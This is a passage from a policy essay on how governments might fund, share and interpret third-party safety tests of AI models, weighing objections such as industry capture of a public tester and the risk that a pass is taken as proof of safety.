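Such an agreement would free scarce testers for other work, but it would also give a government a reason to be lenient with its own companies. The countries could share test records instead of approvals. Suppose British testers found that a model broke into a simulated network in 15% of runs. The United States could accept that number and apply its own limit of 10%, while Britain applied a limit of 20%. A developer would pay for one test and still have to satisfy both governments.

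Governments have some practice at testing AI together. Eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025. Secret tests are harder to share, because foreign testers usually can't get the necessary security clearances.

Thomas also suggests a public registry of open-weight models that the government has tested at its own expense. Companies could offer American users only registered models, and would have to declare that they hadn't fine-tuned them in ways that weakened safeguards or increased dangerous abilities. That would help a startup that used a registered model unchanged. But the startup that fine-tuned a model to defend company networks couldn't honestly sign the declaration without another test, so the registry would have to offer tests for modified models too.

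### Objections to free testing

**Free tests subsidize profitable companies if general taxation funds them.** Under the levy in the example, the large firm pays more than it saves. Revenue is a poor guide to need, because a startup that has just raised $1 billion may have almost no sales. Public support should therefore exclude developers with high spending as well as those with high revenue. The original FRONTIER Act already uses both measures. Its middle tier of duties begins when a developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

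**Large developers would shape the public tester.** They have the money and the experts, and testers need their cooperation. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the regulator's board and let the government supervisor decide which developers the rules cover. The plan is modeled on FINRA, the American securities industry's regulator, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But new independent members would also need the support of most industry members, so large companies could block strict candidates. Only developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations would vote for the industry seats, which excludes nearly all small developers. The objection therefore remains strong against this design. Seats for small and open-source developers would help, as would letting the government set the pass mark.

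**A free public test would drive out private testers.** A firm that charges $500,000 can't compete with a free service, and the public tester might also hire away the firm's staff. The government could avoid this by buying tests from private firms and itself doing only the work that requires secret or dangerous material. IFP's budget has too little money for that, because only about $7 million of its $84 million is for contracts and grants. Even if all of that went to testing, it would buy only 14 tests at $500,000 each.

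**People would treat passing a free test as proof of safety.** This is the hardest objection to answer, because the science of testing is still weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that bad rules could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

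Vague rules can also mislead customers. A White House accord of September 29, 2026, calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who may conduct them, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

A pass is still useful evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 40 of them and raises no false alarms. Ten of the 960 models that pass are dangerous, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 5% before the test to about 1% after a pass. Testers could help people interpret a pass by publishing which abilities they examined, how much they spent on elicitation and what they left out. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as after the developer changes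 the model. Courts could then treat a current pass as evidence that the developer took care over the risks tested, without excusing the developer from responsibility for other risks.
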